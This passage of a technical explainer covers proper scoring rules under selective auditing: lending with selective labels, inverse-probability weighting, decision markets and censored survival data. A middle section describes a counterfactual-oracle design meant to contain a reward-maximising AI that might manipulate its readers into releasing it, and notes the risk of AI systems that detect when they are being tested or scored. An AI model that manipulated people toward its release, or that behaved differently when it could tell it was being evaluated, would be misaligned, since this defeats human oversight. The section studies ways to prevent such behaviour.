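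For a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3, this is highest at r = 0.72. She gives up some accuracy to get many more paid audits.

Now suppose the auditor scores with -(y - r)^2 instead of 1 - (y - r)^2. The two rules differ only by a constant of 1 and elicit the same report under random audits, but here they elicit different reports.

| Report r | Expected payment with 1 - (y - r)^2 | Expected payment with -(y - r)^2 |
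|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 (honest) | 0.24 | -0.06 |
| 0.72 | 0.44 | -0.28 |
| 1 | 0.30 | -0.70 |

When the probability q that a forecaster is audited equals the probability r that she reports, a score made only of penalties leads her to report 0, because every audit lowers her payment and a report of 0 avoids them all. Adding a constant of 1 to the score changes her incentives because she receives it only when audited. It adds r to her expected payment, so the amount depends on her report. Under random audits, the constant adds q whatever she reports.

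An honest report can maximise a forecaster's expected payment only if the slope of that payment is zero at the honest report. The slope there equals the rate at which the audit probability q rises with the report, multiplied by the difference between the expected score of an honest report and the payment c for an unaudited one. So either q must be flat at that point or the expected score must equal c. A single c can't equal the expected score for everyone, because an honest report earns 0.75 on average for someone who believes 0.5 and nearly 1 for someone who is almost certain.

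Checking bold claims more often, as many auditors would find natural, can lead forecasters to overstate their confidence when the score is a reward and understate it when the score is a penalty. Suppose an auditor checks half of all reports of 0.9 or more and 5% of the rest. If he gives the Brier reward for checked reports, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects about 0.04 for reporting 0.7 and 0.375 for reporting 0.9. If he instead imposes the squared error as a penalty, a forecaster who believes 0.95 can cut her expected loss by roughly 90% by reporting 0.89.

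Ranking forecasters on their average score per audit removes the reward for extra audits, but it lets them choose which of their predictions count. For example, a forecaster might believe 0.5 on half of her questions and 0.1 on the rest, again with q = r. Honest reports would give her an average of about 0.78. If she instead reports 0 wherever she believes 0.5, none of those predictions are audited and her average rises to 0.91. Dividing each audited score by its selection probability restores the incentive to report honestly, provided that no report can make that probability zero.

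### When a low report prevents the check

Lenders come close to breaking that condition when they use a model's score to decide who gets a loan. If the model predicts that an applicant won't repay, the lender refuses the loan and never finds out whether the prediction was right.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly retraining on such data can go. In a loan version of their example, 90% of applicants belong to one group and 10% to another, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which can't be negative. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the smaller group and lowers it for the larger one. If the bank could see every outcome, the best setting would be zero, which gives everyone a 50% chance. But if the bank starts with any setting above zero and lends only to applicants with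 at least a 50% chance, it lends only to the smaller group. They all repay, so retraining raises the number to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model then gives the larger group less than a 1% chance of repaying. Nobody in that group gets a loan, so the bank never sees the repayments that would show the prediction is wrong.

The example is deliberately extreme, and no model in it is optimizing for a reward. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range for each rejected applicant's probability of repaying and training the model to do well in a pessimistic case within that range. In their simulated lending experiments, this did nearly as well as training with every applicant's outcome. How well it works elsewhere depends on the range. With no outside knowledge, the range runs from 0 to 1, and the fewer applicants the bank accepts, the more the model depends on the assumed range.

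In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the problem as a graduate student while advising a small-loans company. The company wanted to know whether an algorithm could improve on its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, but there were no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the algorithm would have made.

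D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that limits how wrong a comparison can be. Suppose the people whom the officers turned down but the algorithm would have approved make up 10% of all applicants. If all of them would have repaid, the officers were wrong about each one, and if all would have defaulted, the algorithm was. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide. Trying two groups of officers with different habits can narrow the range, because each group approves some people whom the other would refuse. A bank could also lend to a few rejected applicants at random and accept some bad loans to get the information, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random.

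### The counterfactual oracle

So far a report has affected, at most, whether anyone checks the outcome, but a published forecast can also change the outcome itself. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a trusted AI system that predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction may bankrupt the company, and the system then receives a perfect score for accuracy.

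Random audits don't remove a forecaster's incentive to influence the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the forecaster reports 10%, but is certain to fail if the forecaster reports 100%, because depositors would panic. When audited, a report of 10% scores 0.91 on average and a report of 100% scores 1, so reporting 100% has the higher expected score at any audit rate above zero.

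Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way around the problem that relies on the forecaster's belief conditional on being scored. They define an oracle as an AI system that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assume that it maximizes its reward, that it may be arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would bring it the highest reward available.

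In their design, the *counterfactual oracle*, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process then stores the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is A × S(r, y), as in the simplest audit scheme, except that A = 1 only when nobody reads the report.

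The erasure is random, but A and y can still be related, because a published answer may change what happens. The oracle therefore scores best by reporting the probability of the event given an erasure. In the bank example, this is the chance that the bank fails when nobody has seen a forecast. If that chance is 10%, the oracle does best to report 10%, even if a more alarming answer would have frightened many depositors. As before, selective scoring elicits something other than the probability of what will actually happen, but here the designers intended that.

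Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer matters as much as the erasures. If an answer persuades its reader to set the oracle free, the episode has already ended with a reward of zero. During an erasure, nobody reads the answer. The oracle has no incentive to manipulate people in either case, as long as it optimizes only for the reward from the current episode and can't fool the automatic scorer.

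The oracle can answer several questions at once, with the scores added up after an erasure. It can also name the outcome it thinks most likely and give a probability for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a family of rewards under which the oracle does best by doing both honestly. One of them is 2yr - r^2, where r is the stated probability and y is 1 if the named outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. This equals y - (y - r)^2, the reward that Damani and colleagues later used to train a language model to answer questions and state its confidence.

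The design restricts what people can ask. The automatic scorer must be able to measure the outcome in the episodes where nobody has seen the answer. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody will test the treatment even after an erasure. The operators also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle would maximize its reward by predicting a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, and forecasts could again be self-fulfilling.

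Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the idea with 26 fictional companies, whose profits would be 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a prediction. When people do see it, the company earns 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted one. A small neural network predicted the profit of whichever company it was asked about and learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not in the ones where people read the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6 unobserved, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8.

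A network that learned from the published cases could have predicted them accurately. For the same company it would settle on 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast is accurate partly because publishing it inflates the profit. The counterfactual oracle gives up this accuracy, but it also has no incentive to push profits towards its own predictions. The experiment shows the difference between the two targets, but the network had no way to manipulate anyone, so it doesn't test whether the design would restrain a system that could.

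Whether the loss of accuracy matters depends on the question. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. An engineer, for example, needs to know that a dam will burst if nobody hears the warning. But an investor who wants to know next month's share price after everyone has read the forecast instead gets the price expected if nobody reads it.

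If one question in 100 triggers an erasure, the oracle learns from only 1% of its answers, and the people who asked those questions get no answer. The oracle must also be unable to predict erasures, because otherwise it has no incentive to answer accurately when its answer won't be scored. The same difficulty arises with AI models that can detect when someone is testing them.

Holtman suggests confining the erasures to the oracle's internal model of the world. The system would predict what would happen if people saw a blank screen and report that prediction, so people would always get an answer. But without real erasures, the system would have no observations of how people behave when they see a blank screen. Holtman's partial solution is to learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have given them as little information about the present question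 as a blank screen.

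## Inverse-probability weighting when the selection probability is known

Uneven audits distort reports because some outcomes get scored more often than others. If the auditor knows how likely each audited prediction was to be picked, dividing its score by that probability removes the distortion.

Statisticians have long used the same correction in surveys, and Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952. Suppose a survey visits one in 10 of a country's urban households and one in 50 of its rural ones. To estimate the country's total household spending, the statistician multiplies each urban household's spending by 10 and each rural household's by 50, then adds the results, because each sampled household represents that many households. The chances of a visit can differ, but every household needs some chance, because no weight can make up for households the survey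 could never reach.

### Why the probabilities cancel

An auditor who uses these weights pays A × S(r, y)/q, so unaudited predictions earn nothing. As before, let a1 be the chance of an audit if the event happens and a0 the chance if it doesn't. This time, both may depend on the report and on anything else the auditor knows about the case. The event happens and gets an audit with probability p × a1, and the forecaster then receives S(r, 1)/a1. The event fails to happen and gets an audit with probability (1 - p) × a0, and she then receives S(r, 0)/a0. Her expected payment is

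p × a1 × S(r, 1)/a1 + (1 - p) × a0 × S(r, 0)/a0 = p × S(r, 1) + (1 - p) × S(r, 0).

The right-hand side is what she would expect if the auditor checked everything, so under a strictly proper rule r = p is again the only best report. The audit probabilities cancel as long as neither is zero, so with weights, audits no longer need to be independent of the report and the outcome.

The doctor who believed 0.30 did best to report 0.56 because patients returned to the clinic more often when the infection came back. To correct for this, the clinic can divide his score by 0.9, the return rate after a recurrence, when the infection has come back, and by 0.3, the return rate after a recovery, when it hasn't. The 27% of forecasts scored after a recurrence then count as 30%, and the 21% scored after a recovery count as 70%, so he does best to report 0.30. The clinic has to use the return rate for the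 outcome that occurred. Dividing by the overall return rate of 48% would scale every score equally and leave his best report at 0.56.

Weights can also correct for information that the forecaster doesn't have. In the earlier example, where she couldn't tell high-rate cases from low-rate ones, the auditor checked 10% of the former and 2% of the latter, so the weights are 10 and 50. For 1,000 cases, the numbers are:

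| | Cases | Audits | Audits where the event happened | Weight | Weighted audits | Weighted audits where the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-rate half | 500 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 500 | 400 |
| Low-rate half | 500 | 10 | 2 | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 42 | | 1,000 | 500 |

With weights, the event happens in 500 of 1,000 cases, and the forecaster's best report falls from 0.70 back to her honest belief of 0.5. She still can't tell the two kinds of case apart, but only the auditor needs to know which weight applies. The weights make the score noisier, because ten audits now count for as much as the other 50.

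An auditor can even check bold claims more often, as long as every report has some chance of an audit. The rule q = r, which sets the audit probability equal to the report, breaks this condition when the report is 0. Suppose the penalty for an audited report is its squared error divided by q. A forecaster who believes 0.3 has an expected penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.3, and a larger one if she makes any other report above 0. But if she reports 0, she is never audited and receives no penalty. If the auditor uses q = 0.05 + 0.95r instead, a report of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.30, so her best report is again 0.3.

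A fixed payment for unaudited predictions can also distort reports when the report affects the chance of an audit, because the report then affects the chance of receiving the payment. The same payment did no harm under purely random audits. With q = r and a payment of 0.5 for every unaudited prediction, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 does best to report 0.45, even though the auditor weights the scores correctly.

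### When the forecast decides what gets scored

Many organisations use forecasts to choose between actions, and can then check only the forecast for the action they take. The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people forecast the consequences of each possible action and a decision maker uses the forecasts to pick one. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, give the example of a company choosing between several marketing campaigns. The company wants to know how each would affect sales, but it will see the results only of the campaign it runs. Running a campaign in effect audits its forecast, and the selection probability is the chance that the company runs that campaign.

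Suppose the company is choosing between radio and billboards. A forecaster believes that a radio campaign has a 50% chance of success and a billboard campaign 10%. The company runs whichever has the higher forecast and pays her the Brier reward for that forecast. If she is honest, it runs the radio campaign and she expects 0.75. If she says 5% for radio and 10% for billboards, it runs the billboard campaign and she expects 0.91. Her billboard forecast is honest, and nobody will find out that she lied about radio because that campaign never runs. The company ends up with a 10% chance of success instead of 50%.

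She gains because an honest forecast scores 1 - p(1 - p) on average, which is lowest when p is one half. She therefore scores higher if she steers the company towards whatever is easiest to predict, including near-certain failure. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a traffic forecaster with the same incentive. If jams on one highway are hard to predict, the forecaster can announce a terrible jam there. Drivers will switch to a more predictable road, where her forecast will do well.

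To remove the incentive, the company has to sometimes run the worse-looking campaign, and divide the reward by the probability of choosing the campaign it ran. For example, it could run the better-looking campaign 95% of the time and the other one 5%.

| Forecasts | Always runs the better-looking campaign | Chooses at random, no weights | Chooses at random, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (radio 50%, billboards 10%) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.66 |
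| Lie (radio 5%, billboards 10%) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.46 |

Choosing at random barely helps without weights, because the company will still probably choose billboards if she lies. With weights, each forecast adds its full expected score to the total, however rarely the company runs that campaign. If she reports honestly, her expected score is 0.75 for radio and 0.91 for billboards. If she lies, it is still 0.91 for billboards but only about 0.55 for radio, because that report is far from what she believes.

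### Why every action needs a chance

Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a decision maker who always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that a single forecaster does not get good incentives from any symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike as the Brier reward does, or from any rule in an asymmetric family devised by Robert Winkler. They found other rules that work for a single forecaster, but proved that a trader in a market can always gain by exaggerating.

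Markets are harder because of how they pay forecasters. In Hanson's design, forecasters take turns revising a shared forecast, and each receives the score of her revision minus the score of the forecast she replaced, which avoids paying twice for the same information. Under the Brier reward, a forecaster who moves the shared forecast to her own probability expects to gain the square of the change.

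York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, give an example with a lender who can make only one loan. The market gives one borrower an 80% chance of repaying and another a 60% chance, while a trader believes the chances are 90% and 89%. If she corrects both forecasts, the first borrower gets the loan and her expected payoff is 0.1^2, or 0.01. If she corrects only the second, that borrower gets the loan and her expected payoff is 0.29^2, or about 0.084. The lender loses little here, but the trader would still gain by correcting only the second forecast if she believed that borrower had just an 81% chance. If the lender instead chose the borrower at random and the trader's payoff were weighted by the inverse of the selection probability, she would expect about 0.094 for correcting both forecasts and 0.084 for correcting only the second.

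Yiling Chen, Ian Kash, Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder developed this remedy in papers published in 2011 and 2014. The decision maker chooses at random, gives every action a positive probability, and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. As York and colleagues explain, the 2011 paper also shows that strict properness requires a random choice of this kind. Economists use the term *full support* for the condition that every action has a positive probability, which is positivity applied to actions instead of predictions. If the company will never run the billboard campaign, no result can show whether the forecast for it was accurate, so the forecaster has no strict incentive to forecast it accurately.

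Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of the result. They assume that every action has a positive probability whatever the forecaster reports, and that the forecast can't change what would happen under a given action. The expected weighted score is then the sum of the ordinary expected scores for all the actions. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecaster can maximize that sum only by reporting honest probabilities for every action.

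Asking about each action separately helps to meet the second assumption. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of a large outbreak, and distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. Any forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak, and any lower forecast allows it, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster who gives separate probabilities with and without distancing can correctly answer 0 and 1. Weights don't help if the forecast also affects the outcome in another way, such as when a prediction that a bank will fail frightens its depositors.

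A counterexample in the same paper shows that a forecaster can gain by misreporting when there isn't full support. One action has a 50% chance of success and the other a 25% chance. The decision maker normally takes the first, but takes the second if the forecast is at most 0.4 for the first and at least 0.4 for the second. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75. If she reports 0.4 for both actions, the decision maker takes the second and her expected score rises to 0.79, even though she has misreported that action's 25% chance of success. Inverse-probability weighting has no effect here because the decision maker takes the chosen action with probability 1, so the score is only divided by 1.

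Suppose the decision maker ignores the forecasts a third of the time and flips a coin instead. The lie still scores slightly higher than honesty if the scores are unweighted, 0.78 against 0.76, but weighting them puts honesty ahead, 1.56 against 1.53. Boeken and colleagues also prove that no unweighted scoring rule of the usual kind can work for every way of choosing actions, even if every action always has some chance of being chosen.

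The same incentives can guide software that learns from its scores. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used strictly proper decision scores to train simulated agents that made forecasts for a shared series of decisions.

### The cost of choosing at random

A company that uses this scheme must sometimes run a campaign it expects to do worse. In the radio and billboards example, running the billboards 5% of the time lowers the company's chance of success from 50% to 48%. Running them 1% of the time would lower it by only 0.4 percentage points, but the company would have to multiply the reward for the billboard forecast by 100, so payments would vary much more. Some organisations wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of having to take the worse option. York and colleagues say that decisions about construction projects and loans would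 be difficult to make at random.

Forecasters must also believe that the company will run whichever campaign the random draw picks. If the draw picks the billboards, the company already has the forecasts and would do better to run the radio campaign. Suppose it announces a 5% chance for the worse-looking campaign and calculates payments from that figure, but the forecaster expects it to overrule half of the draws that pick that campaign. Reporting honestly is then worth about 1.22 to her. Reporting 23% for radio and 24% for billboards is worth about 1.25, and it makes the company favour the wrong campaign. In this example, honesty is better for her only if she expects the company to honour at least about 63% of those draws. A public source of random numbers would prove that the draw was fair, but the company would still need a way to commit itself to the result.

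Forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer note that the probabilities in a market can depend on the final forecast, which only the last trader knows when she makes her report. Because the probabilities cancel, the other traders need to trust only that every action has some chance of being chosen and that the market will divide their scores by the true probability.

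### Who bears the losses

Dividing by small probabilities can cause large losses. A trader who makes the shared forecast worse owes the market money, and the weight multiplies her debt too. Wang and Pfeiffer avoid such debts by having traders buy securities, contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. In an ordinary prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.30 serves as a forecast of 30%. In their decision market, a contract pays 1/q dollars if the decision maker takes a particular action, which has probability q, and a particular outcome follows. A buyer who thinks the outcome has probability p if that action is taken expects to receive q × p × 1/q = p dollars, as in an ordinary market.

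They prove that a trader's expected profit is the same as with weighted scores, but the worst possible losses are different. In their numerical example, there are two actions and both forecasts start at 50%. The market uses a logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A trader lowers the forecast to about 12% for one action and raises it to about 73% for the other. If the decision maker takes the unpromising action 5% of the time, their formulas give these worst cases:

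| | Weighted scores | Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's largest loss | $28.68 | $2.05 |
| Market creator's largest loss | $11.32 | $37.95 |

With securities, the trader can't lose more than she paid for her contracts, although she now also loses what she spent on contracts for any action the decision maker doesn't take. The market creator takes on much more risk. If the decision maker takes the unpromising action and it fails, the creator owes the trader $40. Nobody knows in advance how many contracts traders will buy, so no deposit is certain to cover what the creator might owe.

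Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that insurers could take over part of this risk. An insurer would receive a fixed sum in advance and pay out if the decision maker took an unlikely action. The decision maker could then afford to give worse-looking actions smaller probabilities, but would still have to take them occasionally.

### Uncertainty about other people's reports

In some settings, forecasters' uncertainty about one another can replace the random draw. York and colleagues consider a lender in a poor community where many people have no credit history. The lender asks several residents how likely each applicant is to repay, averages their answers, and lends to every applicant whose average is above a threshold. This rule involves no chance, but each resident reports without seeing the others' answers, so she is unsure which applicants will get loans.

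The lender must still design the payments carefully, because it learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Suppose the lender asks one resident, lends if she reports more than a 60% chance of repayment, and pays her a quadratic score under which any honest forecast earns something on average. If she believes the chance is 50%, she will report just over 60%, because she earns nothing if there is no loan. York and colleagues instead use a score that pays her when the borrower repays and charges her when the borrower defaults. They set the amounts so that an honest resident whose belief is exactly at the threshold expects to earn zero. She then wants the loan to go ahead only if she thinks the chance of repayment is above the threshold.

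With several residents, each resident's threshold is the lowest report from her that would get the applicant a loan, given what the others have reported. Honesty is her only best strategy, provided the others' reports might be favourable enough to secure the loan even if she reported 0%, because there is then some chance that the lender will test her report, whatever she believes about the applicant.

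This scheme can reward a dishonest report when the lender can't fund every good applicant. In one of their examples, three residents advise on two applicants, and the lender can make one loan. The average reports are 57% for the first applicant and 55% for the second, but one resident believes the chances are 40% and 85%. If she is honest, the first applicant gets the loan and she expects 0.07. If she reports 0% for the first applicant, the second gets the loan and she expects 0.17.

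York and colleagues solve this with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for what her participation costs everyone else. Each resident receives a fixed amount if the borrower repays, but pays a charge if her reports change who gets the loan. Suppose the fixed amount is one third of a dollar and the lender has no minimum threshold. The resident expects about $0.13 if she reports honestly. If she lies to get the second applicant the loan, she expects about $0.28 from repayment but pays about $0.17 for overriding the other two residents, which leaves about $0.12.

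These incentives depend on how uncertain the residents are. If they compare answers beforehand, a resident may learn that an applicant has no chance of a loan whatever the resident says, and then she loses nothing by lying about that applicant. The method also doesn't suit a market where traders can watch the forecasts change. In 2021 a first trial was under way with 100 agricultural borrowers in Uganda.

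### Paying for good recommendations

A decision maker who only wants to know which action to take can pay the forecaster for results. Suppose the company pays 1 if its campaign succeeds and 0 if it fails. The forecaster expects to receive 0.5 if the company runs the radio campaign and 0.1 if it runs the billboards, so she wants it to choose radio. But she expects 0.5 from any pair of forecasts that puts radio ahead, so she loses nothing by saying that radio has a 99% chance.

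The company can get an accurate probability for the campaign it runs by adding a small Brier reward. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the company multiplies the Brier reward by less than the smallest difference between the actions' expected results, which is 0.4 here. With a multiplier of 0.2, an honest report earns 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, while a report that gets the company to run the billboards earns only about 0.28.

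With a yes-or-no outcome and a payment of 1 for success, the multiplier can be as high as 1, however close the actions are. With a multiplier of 1, the total reward is, apart from a constant, y - (y - r)^2, the formula that Damani and colleagues used to train a language model. An honest forecaster expects p^2 from an action that succeeds with probability p, so she prefers the action most likely to succeed.

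Under these rules, nobody checks the forecast for the action not taken, so the forecaster can report anything for it that doesn't change the decision. The rules also don't fix the problem in a market that pays each trader for the change in score, because the payment for success is the same before and after her revision and cancels out. In the example with one loan, the trader would still expect 0.01 for correcting both forecasts and 0.084 for correcting only the second.

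A decision maker who can observe several outcomes under the same forecasts has another option. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing only the gap between the report and the true frequency, without the p(1 - p) term that makes predictable actions attractive. If an action succeeds in a share s of n trials, the penalty for a report of r is

(s - r)^2 - s(1 - s)/(n - 1).

The second term corrects for luck, so the average penalty is exactly (p - r)^2. The decision maker needs at least two trials of an action to calculate the penalty, but doesn't need to know the selection probabilities. In the radio and billboards example, the forecaster would expect a penalty of zero if she were honest, and also if she lied about radio to get the billboards chosen. She would no longer gain from the lie, but she would expect to lose from it only if there were a chance that the company would run the radio campaign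 anyway.

All of these methods assume that the forecaster doesn't care which action the decision maker takes, except for its effect on her payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The weather forecaster gets a kickback if the mayor chooses the hall. The mayor will see whether it rains in either case, so weighting doesn't help. Boutilier adjusts the forecaster's payment so that her score and her private benefit together form a proper scoring rule.

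Suppose the mayor uses the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 40%, and the kickback is worth 0.04 on the scale of the Brier reward. A forecaster whose belief is between 20% and 40% then gains by reporting 40%. If the mayor deducts 0.04 whenever she uses the hall, the forecaster has no reason to lie. If the deduction is off by 0.01, only a forecaster whose belief is within ten percentage points of the threshold can gain by misreporting.

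## When the selection probability has to be estimated

An auditor who draws the sample knows each prediction's selection probability. Often, though, nobody draws a sample, and predictions go unscored because hospitals lose records, patients move away, or a forecasting site annuls a question with ambiguous wording. Anyone weighting the remaining scores then has to estimate how likely each prediction was to be scored.

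### Estimating q from features

The simplest way to estimate q is to group similar cases and calculate the fraction scored in each group. If a hospital has outcomes for 50 of 500 patients in one ward and 10 of 500 in another, the estimates of q are 0.10 and 0.02. If there are too many features to group by, an analyst can fit a statistical model that uses them to predict whether a case gets scored. This requires the features of every case, but not the outcomes.

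The resulting weights remove the distortion only if, in addition to positivity, scoring is independent of the outcome among cases with the same features. Statisticians call this condition *missing at random*. The name is confusing because the chance of being scored can still vary a great deal between groups. Testing the condition would require the missing outcomes, so the scored cases can't show whether it holds.

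Leaving out a feature that matters can undo the correction entirely. In the earlier example, the two halves had event rates of 80% and 20% and selection probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02. An analyst who doesn't know which half each case belongs to sees 60 scored cases out of 1,000, assumes q = 0.06 for all of them, and gives each a weight of 16.7.

| | Scored cases | Events among them | Weighted cases | Weighted events |
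|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-rate half | 50 | 40 | 833 | 667 |
| Low-rate half | 10 | 2 | 167 | 33 |
| Total | 60 | 42 | 1,000 | 700 |

A forecaster who can't tell the halves apart scores best once again by reporting 0.70, as if there were no weights, even though the true rate is 0.50. The weighted cases still add up to 1,000, so checking that total would not reveal the mistake.

### Survival forecasts

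Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades. A survival forecast gives the probability that a patient will die, or have some other event, within a certain time. Follow-up may end first, because the patient moves away or the study closes. This is called *censoring*, and researchers then know only that the event had not happened when follow-up ended.

Leaving out the censored patients distorts the scores even if dropping out has nothing to do with health. The study records a death at six months if the patient stays that long, but it records survival past two years only if she stays for two years. Deaths are therefore more likely to be scored than survivals.

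Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 patients a probability of dying within two years, and half of those still alive after one year leave the study then.

| | Patients | Outcome known | Chance of staying long enough | Weight | Weighted patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die in year 1 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Die in year 2 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 200 |
| Alive after 2 years | 600 | 300 | 0.5 | 2 | 600 |

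Half of the 600 patients with known outcomes died, although the true death rate is 0.40. If the scores are unweighted, a forecaster who can't tell patients apart does best by reporting 0.50.

Erika Graf and colleagues proposed the standard correction in 1999. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, set it out in detail. Let r be the reported probability of death by time t, and let G(s) be the probability that a patient's follow-up lasts until time s. The score then depends on what happened to the patient:

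- If she died at an earlier time s while in the study, the Brier reward 1 - (1 - r)^2 is divided by G(s).
- If she was still in the study and alive at time t, the Brier reward 1 - r^2 is divided by G(t).
- If she left before t, the score is zero.

Each score is divided by the chance that the study would have recorded that outcome. In the example, a death in the first year counts once, and a death in the second year or a two-year survival counts twice. The weighted total has 400 deaths among 1,000 patients, so the best report is again 0.40.

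Graf and colleagues estimated G with the Kaplan-Meier method, which multiplies together the shares of remaining patients who stay in each period. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) describes this as an ordinary survival analysis with the labels swapped, so that leaving the study counts as the event. In the example, 400 of the 800 patients alive after one year stay, which gives the 0.5 in the table.

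### When the censoring model is wrong

Thomas Gerds and Martin Schumacher showed in 2006 that the weighted score approaches the full score as the sample grows. Prince, Bommert and colleagues stress in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (2025) that this requires a correct model of censoring. The Kaplan-Meier method gives every patient the same G, which is often wrong.

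Suppose half the patients in the example live near the hospital and never leave the study. The other half live far away, and 80% of those alive after one year leave. Both halves have the same 40% chance of dying. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance of staying is 60% for every patient. A forecaster who doesn't know where patients live still scores best by reporting 0.40. One who does know scores best by reporting about 0.35 for those nearby and 0.57 for those far away, even though their risk is the same.

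Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* that the Brier score with Kaplan-Meier weights is proper if censoring is unrelated to the patients' features, but may not be proper otherwise. In an example they constructed, a false forecast had a lower, and therefore better, average penalty than the true one (0.204 versus 0.220). They attribute the problem to the difficulty of estimating the weights, not to the score itself.

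The obvious fix is to let G depend on the patient's features. *Survival Models* (Alberge, Maladière and colleagues, 2024) does this for a logarithmic score that covers several competing causes of death, and proves that the score is strictly proper if the weights are right. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) tests wrong weights in a simulation where dropping out depended on features that the censoring model ignored. With Kaplan-Meier weights, the true forecast still ranked first. With weights from a standard curve fitted to the censoring times, the error was only enough to reverse a close ranking, in which one version of the Brier score gave a slightly wrong forecast a penalty of 0.1273 and the true forecast 0.1279.

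A censoring model can also have features that are too informative. Kvamme and Borgan studied customers of KKBox, a music streaming service, where the event was cancelling a subscription and the data ended on 29 January 2017. A forecaster might have to predict whether a customer who joined six months before that date will cancel within a year. If she cancels in the first six months, the forecast gets a score. If she is still subscribed after a year, that outcome falls outside the data. A censoring model that uses her joining date will estimate a zero chance of recording that outcome, and the forecaster will do best by reporting a 100% chance of cancelling. Positivity fails here, so no weight can correct the problem.

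Kvamme and Borgan found signs of the problem in the real data. They compared a survival model with classifiers trained only on customers whose outcomes were known. Training on only those customers makes cancellation look too common. With Kaplan-Meier weights, the classifiers scored better than the survival model at long horizons. Weights based on customers' features mostly reversed this, but the classifiers still scored better at the very longest horizons. When the end of follow-up is known for everyone, Kvamme and Borgan suggest scoring only the customers who joined early enough to be followed for the whole horizon. This excludes customers who joined later, even if they cancelled early, and the remaining scores need no weights.

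Flexible censoring models sometimes produce tiny probabilities, so one patient's weight can dominate the score. Analysts often cap the weights, which makes the score less noisy but adds bias. In the example with true weights of 10 and 50, a cap of 20 would move the best report from 0.50 to 0.63. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) raises any estimated probability below 0.02 to 0.02, and notes that this doesn't protect against a wrong model.

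*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that the weighted Brier score can reward forecasters for understating survival even when G is known exactly, if some people would never have the event and never leave the study. But its calculation averages only over people who eventually have the event or leave. People who do neither are still in the study at time t, so the standard formula scores them. Including them removes the bias, and neither Rindt and colleagues nor Kvamme and Borgan find such a bias in their derivations. The paper also suggests that a score averaged over many horizons should leave out the latest ones, for example those beyond the 80th percentile of follow-up times. This advice doesn't depend on the claim about bias.

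### Adding a model of the outcome

An analyst who doubts her weights can add a second model, which estimates each case's probability of the event from its features. Call this estimate m. For every prediction, scored or not, she first calculates the score that the report r would earn on average if m were right:

M = m × S(r, 1) + (1 - m) × S(r, 0).

She then corrects this using the outcomes she has. If w is one divided by the estimated selection probability, the payment is

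M + A × w × [S(r, y) - M].

The payment is unbiased if either the weights or the outcome model is right, a property statisticians call *double robustness*. With the right weights, the correction replaces M with the true expected score on average, however bad the outcome model is. The correction averages zero if the outcome model is right, however bad the weights are.

For a group of cases with the same features, the best report is off by

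(m - true event rate) × (1 - q × w),

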